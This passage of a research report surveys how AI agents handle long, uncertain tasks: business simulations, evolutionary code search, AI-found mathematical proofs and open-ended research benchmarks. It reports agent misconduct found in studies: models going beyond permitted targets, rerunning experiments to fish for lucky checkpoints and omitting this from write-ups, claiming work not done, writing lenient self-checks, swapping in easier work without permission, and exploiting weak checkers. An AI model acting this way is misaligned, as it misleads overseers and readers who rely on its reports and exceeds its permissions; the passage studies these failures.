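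A full year produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average, enough to fill a one-million-token context window at least 60 times. The harness therefore provides notes and reminders. An agent that does not use them well may forget which supplier overcharged it months earlier.

These were the leading average balances over five runs, before the release of the November 2026 models:

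| Model | Balance after a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is larger than their two margins of error combined, so it is probably real. The order of the next few models is much less certain. Astra made a profit of about $41 a day. A bank balance has no natural maximum, so the ranking alone cannot show how close Astra came to running the business as well as possible.

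The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. They also buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Andon Labs reports that the leading models share these traits, which does not prove that either one causes the higher balance. But steady tool use does show that an agent can keep working towards one goal through thousands of messages.

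An agent could negotiate as well in its first month as in its last and still finish with a large balance, so a large balance does not show that the agent gets better at business. The record balance has risen by about $822 for each month between model releases, but that is progress from one model to the next.

### When to abandon an approach

Persistence helps only if the approach can work. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its approach is workable, and that each attempt with a workable approach succeeds one time in five. After *k* failures in a row, the chance that the approach is workable is

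0.8^*k* / (0.8^*k* + 1)

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is a fifth of that:

| Failures so far | Approach is workable | Next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |

If another approach offers a 5% chance of success per attempt, the agent should switch after five failures. But an agent that remembers only its last two failures will always estimate its current approach's chance at 7.8%, so it will never switch, and it can look stubborn when the cause is poor memory.

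Even an agent with perfect memory needs some idea of how often a workable approach succeeds in order to interpret its failures. Suppose it starts out thinking an approach has a 50% chance of being workable, then fails five times. That chance falls to about 25% if workable approaches succeed one time in five, but only to 49.9% if they succeed one time in a thousand. On an unknown route, the agent may not know which rate is closer to the truth, so it cannot easily tell an approach that will never work from one that is merely difficult.

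Memory can also make an agent give up too soon. If an experiment fails because of a typing error and the agent notes that "the method does not work", it may never try the method again. A better note would record what the agent did, what happened, and why it thinks the attempt failed, so that it can reconsider the method if it later finds the error.

EBR-bench provides some evidence that agents change course too rarely. The choice of deck is the most important decision in a playthrough, because the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Players choose from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck. At launch, each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some models used only one type. Newer models were not clearly better at varying their decks, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks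 as the newer Opus 4.8.

These agents had little reason to be so cautious, since a bad practice game would not lower their scores. In September, Epoch AI added a harness in which up to four helpers can play at once, partly because models kept repeating the same strategies. In some of the 30-game runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead gave up the chance to practise by ending games 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the scored ones.

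Agents also struggle to backtrack in longer, more open-ended work. MINT Lab's summary of a study of research agents lists ineffective backtracking among the reasons the agents failed.

An agent that keeps going on an impossible task may also break rules to finish it. After an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that stays within its limits can still spend days on an approach that will never work.

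## Repeated search when results can be checked automatically

An agent that fails on nearly every attempt can still reach its goal if it can make many attempts and has a checker, an automatic procedure that determines whether, or how well, an attempt succeeded. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will succeed.

The card game Set is a good example. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. There are 81 cards, and the largest collection that contains no set has 20. With eight features, there would be 6,561 cards and about 10^1975 possible collections, too many to try them all, but a program can easily check any one of them. Any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set, so for a collection of 512 cards the program goes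 through all 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third card is never in the collection.

### Propose, check, keep and vary

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, found such a collection with 512 cards, while the largest that people had found had 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in January 2024. Its language model wrote short functions for deciding which card to add next, rather than listing the cards itself. A fixed program used each function to build a collection and count its cards. The model then wrote new functions based on those that had led to larger collections.

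AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method to longer programs and many more kinds of problem. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a checker that gives any program a score.
2. The harness picks some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes changed versions of these programs.
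4. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
5. The harness saves the best of the versions that work correctly.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The model's changes are guided, unlike natural mutations, because it has learned from a great deal of code which changes tend to make sense.

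A harness that saved only the highest scorers would soon hold many near copies of one program, and the search would stall when that design could not improve further. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can prevent this with islands or MAP-Elites. Islands are separate populations that mostly evolve on their own. MAP-Elites groups programs by some property, such as length, and keeps the best in each group. If the best long program scores 9 and the best short one scores 6, the harness keeps both, so the short design has a chance to improve. This gives some protection against deceptive objectives, but only if the chosen property puts the designs that matter in different groups.

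Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has helped design Google's processors and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems. The method doesn't depend on one company's software, since other developers soon built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) also cites EvoX and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with the same budget.

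Repeated search does depend on human input. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months on their AlphaEvolve experiments. They discovered constraints they had not thought to state and changed the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. The experts did not know how to reach a solution, but they helped find one by adjusting the score.

### How many attempts it takes

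If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all of them fail. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts (*p* = 0.001) has about a 98% chance of at least one success in 4,000. A person who had to read every attempt would find such an agent useless, but with an automatic checker it is nearly as good as one that always succeeds, apart from the cost.

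Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, because they usually come from the same model and reflect the same knowledge and blind spots. If the model begins every proof with the same false assumption, more attempts will fail for the same reason.

Suppose that there is a 50% chance that the model can solve a problem at all. If it can, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.002, and if it can't, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success, but many attempts are worth much less:

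| Attempts | Independent, each with a 0.1% chance | Half the time, no attempt can work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 50% |

In the last column, more attempts can never raise the chance above 50%. Raising it further would require changing the attempts, such as by using a different model, writing a new prompt or supplying a fact the model lacked.

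In an evolutionary search, attempts also depend on each other because each program descends from earlier ones. A bad choice in the starting program may survive in all its descendants. But this dependence is also the method's main strength. When the score rises with each improvement, the search can keep part of a solution and build on it, just as the clicks in Simon's example let someone open a safe one dial at a time. Independent attempts are like trying combinations on his silent safe, where nothing carries over from one trial to the next.

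In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sophisticated search adds. They used open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and checked proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematics. Their most capable agent solved 9 of 353 problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest. So the model and the checker were enough to find the proofs, and the sophisticated search mostly saved money.

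### When the checker accepts a wrong answer

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to mistakes by the checker. If a worthless attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, an agent that makes 4,000 of them has about a 98% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Suppose a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, and its checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 4,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 4 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where the model is right once in a million attempts, the checker will still accept about 40 wrong answers in 4,000 attempts, but there will probably be no right ones to accept. A checker that works well enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, even if its error rate is the same.

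An agent can also exploit a checker's weaknesses to raise its score, which makes the checker's errors far more frequent than they would be by chance. Extra attempts are safe only if the checker is almost impossible to fool.

Lean comes close because it accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel can confirm that every step follows from the axioms and what has already been proved. The kernel will reject a model's invalid proof, however confidently it is written. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes how such a kernel can certify very large proofs.

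Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a model might prove something true but easier than the original problem. Turing Agent therefore has one agent translate the claim faithfully into Lean and another prove it. A person can still check the translation, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

Most fields have no automatic checker like Lean. Google DeepMind points out that when AlphaEvolve proposes a promising catalyst, a chemist still has to make it and measure how well it works. The search can use a computer model to score millions of catalysts, but it will then favour those the model scores too highly as well as those that are good.

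### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence that a model can succeed without knowing the route in advance comes from mathematical results in autumn 2026. At the start of that year, AI had barely begun to solve open problems without help. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of the problem in January. At the time, it was the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by AI for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

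By August, an internal OpenAI model had solved ten much harder problems, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, which solved or advanced 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

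*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contains full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs, which have to cover infinitely many cases.

This experiment mostly used one prompt on each of 4,000 problems, whereas the formula describes 4,000 attempts at one problem. The model solved or advanced about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. A mathematician who cared about only one problem would have had roughly those odds if it was typical of the list. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so the odds probably depend heavily on which problems people choose.

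One of the papers concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had long been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of constant width, however narrow, beside the line where the real part is 1. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. The proof took more than OpenAI's standard procedure, so it is a poor example of what a single prompt can do, but a Lean proof confirms the result. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error in translating the theorem into Lean.

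In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. No person could check a proof that long by reading it, so the result depends on an automatic checker. Because Alpöge and Claude worked together, the result is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone.

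Anthropic's next result is stronger evidence of that kind. On December 2, the company published an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a consistent way, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. When a globe spins, for example, points on its axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-defined lengths and angles, must have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

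The exact statement matters here because mathematicians already knew of such operators on some Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces in which angles need not be defined. A proof that used one of those spaces instead would have been correct but not new. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof separately, and it passed checks by three different Lean kernels.

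Only 42% of the October papers had a complete Lean proof at release, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. As far as the published record of the three withdrawals shows, these corrections affect a small part of the release and none of the results Lean had fully checked.

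### Long reasoning instead of outside trials

Most of the October results did not come from the kind of search that AlphaEvolve performs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about 11 times that amount for each problem it solved or advanced.

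Such a budget rules out a huge team of agents. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

The model had one prompt and millions of tokens, so it must have done much of its searching in its own reasoning. It could try an idea, find a contradiction and start again without outside feedback. Even sceptics of these results emphasize the role of long reasoning. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus relays the computer scientist Cal Newport's point that an earlier OpenAI model, which disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, was tuned to reason at great length, which gives it something like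 a memory.

Long reasoning can achieve so much in mathematics because a theorem follows from its axioms and definitions, so the model already has the facts it needs and only has to find the steps. The October results are therefore excellent evidence about whether models can find unknown steps, but very little about whether they can explore an unknown environment.

OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the rest, outsiders can't tell how often the model changed direction or whether a prompt contained a useful hint.

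### Training a model in fewer steps

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, tested a search that does need outside trials. Agents tried to bring a small language model's error at predicting text below a fixed level in as few training steps as possible. Counting steps instead of seconds meant that a faster or cooler machine could not improve the score.

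The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. The best claimed result by people was 2,600. Each agent could edit the training program and run experiments on eight powerful processors, but had no internet access. Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting more than a week. These are some of the best results:

| Model | Training steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
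|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

To stop agents from succeeding by luck, the checker trained each proposed method eight times from starting points that the agent could not change. The average error had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand claims. Earlier agents had abused a looser rule. This time, an independent model reviewed the runs every hour, and hundreds of its reports recorded no cheating.

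Most of the models found similar ideas. The stronger ones did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. They repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after changing other parts of the method. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one test, or treated a crash in their own code as a failure of the idea. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs.

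Fable also tested pairs of changes that made training worse individually but helped when combined. One such experiment, late in the process, saved 31 steps. A simple loop that keeps only improvements would have discarded both changes before trying them together.

Some of the agents' theories failed when tested on the real task. Kimi K3 used a small simulation to improve a formula that evens out the sizes of the changes made at each training step. The new formula made them almost perfectly even in the simulation, but in actual training it raised the error slightly, from 3.28684 to 3.28895. Better reasoning might have predicted this, but one training run was enough to show it.

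The exact ranking is uncertain. Two runs of the same model typically finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to show which is better. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, and for different lengths of time. Fable ran for 8.7 days and Opus 5 for 2.9 days. After the first day, Fable and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart, but both stayed ahead of the other models when Prime Intellect compared them at equal budgets.

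None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Everything that worked resembled techniques in the literature, which surprised Prime Intellect because the models seemed to understand those techniques deeply. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or the task discouraged originality. An agent can make steady progress on this task by tuning and combining known techniques, while a new idea may need many failed experiments before it beats a well-tuned old one. Denying the agents access to research papers made them slightly more creative, which suggests the setup was at least partly responsible.

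Even without new methods, a search that tests many ideas can produce an excellent result though most of the ideas are poor. This helps when a score can pick out the best idea, but much less when someone has to choose an idea before testing it.

### Recombination and unknown routes

A sceptic could argue that all these systems recombine old ideas until something scores well. The Prime Intellect results and some of the proofs support this view. The paper on the zeta function introduces a new counting tool, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. According to Slashdot's excerpt from *Scientific American*, mathematicians will need months to tell whether the October proofs contain important new ideas or are "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques."

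The models had not simply memorized the answers. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, mathematicians kept ten research problems unpublished so that the solutions could not be in any training data. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six of them. The later proofs also answered questions that had been open for decades, so there were no known answers to copy.

Even if the new proofs only combine old techniques, finding the right combination can be extremely hard. If a proof needs five of 1,000 known techniques in the right order, there are 1,000^5, or 10^15, possible sequences. Testing one per second would take about 32 million years. Experts knew many of the techniques and had strong reasons to look for a combination, but had not found one. Yuen, who spent a couple of years on a related problem as a graduate student, describes the August results in *On OpenAI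 and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) as answers to questions he deeply cares about.

A proof can also avoid the route that experts expected. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can determine, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To find out whether the same is true for solutions in fractions, they looked for a certain kind of formula that would distinguish whole numbers from other fractions, but nobody could find one. OpenAI's model gave a 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for fractions either, without using such a formula. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had independently confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

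A route made of familiar steps is still unknown until somebody finds it, so the objection doesn't undermine the claim that models can find unknown routes. It is stronger as a warning about which goals they can reach. A goal might require a concept that no combination of existing ones supplies, and a checker can't reward an idea that the model never proposes. OpenAI's model produced no result worth publishing on more than 3,600 of its problems. More attempts or a better model may solve some of them. If the rest turn out to need new concepts, while those it solved did not, the sceptics will have identified a real limit.

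## Open-ended research, where no automatic check exists

Lean can check a proof only after somebody has chosen a statement worth proving. Much research never produces anything a program could check. A researcher has to choose a question, run experiments that may settle little, and decide whether an idea that isn't working deserves another month. If an idea works, she still has to judge whether the result is good enough to interest other experts.

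Weak evidence makes all of these decisions harder. Suppose a new training method improves a model's test score by 1 point, but random variation in a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 2 points. One comparison will show no improvement 31% of the time, so a researcher who drops every idea that fails its first test will discard nearly a third of ideas like this one. Averaging 16 comparisons cuts the risk to about 2% but takes 16 times as much compute. A useless method will also look like an improvement in half of all single comparisons.

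The number of comparisons an idea deserves depends on how much it would matter if it worked and what else the researcher could do with the time. People learn to judge this through experience, and they often disagree. Evaluators can test agents on this kind of work by asking experts to grade it, or by hiding a known discovery from the agents and seeing how close they come to it.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

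In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts grade an agent's research, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave the agent the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

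One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records, and can lose accuracy without warning when new records differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that detects drops in accuracy without access to the correct answers and ignores harmless changes in the data. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

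The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. They could start helper agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. They initially had five days. Both then reported they were done, but their own reviewer still recommended a weak rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a fault in the harness and asked for more readable drafts.

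The original authors gave these grades:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders. Nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They were interested in one small result as well, that a model trained to imitate the style of misaligned answers picked up the style without becoming broadly harmful.

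The agents did poorly once their first ideas ran into trouble. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration of three methods. It tried one, got some positive results after five hours, and ignored the other two. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based mostly on small experiments with artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the weakest ones.

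Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five kinds of failure. The agents had poor judgement about what makes a result publishable, and they did not respond creatively when a study had a basic flaw. The personality agent's own reviewer repeatedly rejected its drafts, often for the same reasons that the human graders later gave. The agent treated serious objections much like trivial ones, and answered them by adding caveats or claiming less. David Africa, who graded that paper, noticed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

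They also failed to backtrack. Both reran experiments and corrected details, but neither abandoned its approach and started again, although either could have given the question to a helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They used their resources badly, spending less than half of the $3,000. Finally, they drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

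A different model in a different harness made most of the same mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same limits on time and money. Sol clearly improved on the other agents by finding and using real data that had changed over time. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It also ended with a negative finding and no new contribution. Sol's spending too fast and the other agents' spending too little both suggest that models are bad at judging what a budget will buy.

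### How much two rejections can prove

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. The survey's median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would be at least a weak accept. If that was right, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even agents that succeeded 70% of the time would fail twice in a row in 9% of cases. The logs are more useful evidence because the same mistakes appeared in both projects and with both models.

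The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion. The harness fault forced 14 restarts in the alarm run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since both runs failed in similar ways.

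In a *Nature* article republished by Huxiu (2026), an outside expert says that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve their harness. After the agents explored too little in pilot runs, the researchers told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a helper judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still settled too soon. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the harness, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and did not fix the underlying problems.

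Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could affect how they designed and interpreted the study. They published the reviews, and the logs for the paper now public, so others can check. Their co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

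### Rediscovering a hidden method

InnovationEval, the Epoch AI test described at the start of this report, scores agents by measurement instead of graders' opinions. It compares the gain from an agent's own technique with the gain from the hidden human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access.

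On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. Over similar training times, and counting only what the task allowed, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 reached 2%, and Owen and Bye conclude that its technique did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The models recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. It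 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described their new mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work that the methods came from.

Searching for a good method is not easy in this task, even though the finished work gets a score. The agent can score an idea only after turning it into working code, choosing the settings and training a model with it. Even then, one bad setting can make a good idea score as badly as a bad one. The agent can therefore use the score to rank finished methods, but not to decide which unfinished idea to pursue.

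Fable 5's results on two tasks illustrate the difference. In Prime Intellect's contest to train a model in fewer steps, it closed most of the gap to the human record using at most about 1,670 processor-hours. In InnovationEval, it achieved almost nothing with nearly twice as many. An agent could raise its contest score through a series of small changes, but in InnovationEval it first had to think of a new idea, SDPO. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in other ways, including the resources each experiment required.

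Results for newer models are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these models matched the score in the original paper.

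These later results are poor evidence about invention, since the models no longer had to invent anything, but they do show that having the right idea was not enough. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, much as the alarm agent rejected its ideas after weak tests. A model that can't make a known method work would probably also discard a good idea of its own.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses a similar design with five published papers. The agent gets each paper's data, tests and earlier methods, but not the method the paper proposed. An agent running GPT-5 beat a published result in one run, but it was so unreliable overall that *ResearchGym* describes a sharp gap between capability and reliability. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the one success is more informative than the failures. It suggests that even then an agent could sometimes find a competitive method.

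### Fifteen directions from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that also used questions nobody had answered. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. All the work could be done on a computer. About half of the questions had no single score to improve. One of these was how much hardware noise a quantum calculation can tolerate before its answer becomes useless, and the agent had to decide which experiments would settle that.

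The scientists chose the direction, so agents did not have to find a question worth asking. They also received a full list of the requirements. These covered integrity (whether the paper matched the code and records), completeness, and whether the results met the scientist's standard. Nine agents wrote a paper on each of the 15 questions. None of the 135 papers met every requirement, and 114 failed the integrity check:

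| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Integrity requirements met | Other requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
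| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The zero makes the best agents look worse than they were, because a paper failed if it missed a single requirement. If a paper had to meet 20 independent requirements, an agent that met each one 83.6% of the time would meet all of them in about 3% of papers. More papers fell short on record-keeping (128) than on the scientific targets (83). In those 128, the agent left out required files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, or kept inadequate ones. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the requirements in each category, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's standard on four of its 15 papers.

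The integrity failures are more serious. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Some of this may have been carelessness rather than deceit, but either would mislead a reader who trusted the paper. The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in the final papers, and the personality agent ran a fair test of a rival method even though the result overturned the agent's own main claim. The main agents were instructed to double-check their helpers, and caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented results. This checking may explain part of the difference.

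To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments had never been scheduled. Later reviews relied on that result.

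In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and did not go back to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, put considerable effort into improving its new method, but the method still missed a target for data efficiency and did worse than the old one on all three materials it was supposed to transfer to. Sol wrote the paper anyway and reported these shortfalls in it. An honest negative result can be good science, but the task was to find a method that worked, and Sol could have continued. In 21 attempts, the agent replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

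Lee and colleagues set no time limit and relaunched an agent up to five times if it judged its own work incomplete. Within each agent's attempts, longer runs were no better than shorter ones. This is consistent with agents stopping because they wrongly believe they have finished, but harder questions may also have taken longer.

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which may have favoured it. It graded each paper four times against requirements that the scientists had edited, so the grades are less arbitrary than a general impression of quality. A later benchmark, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), gave agents even more freedom by having them devise both the experiments and the measures of success. It gave five models 12 hours for each of 25 machine learning problems and reports that all five fell below the target.

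### Choosing between research proposals

If agents could recognize good research, they could at least use that ability to correct their own work. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations raised many of the same objections as the experts. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers' rejections don't show whether they could have recognized a good one.

TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), measures this ability directly. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and chooses the better one, and the researchers compare its choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers estimated that a human judge would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, did no better than chance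 when Sarah Wang reran the test in November.

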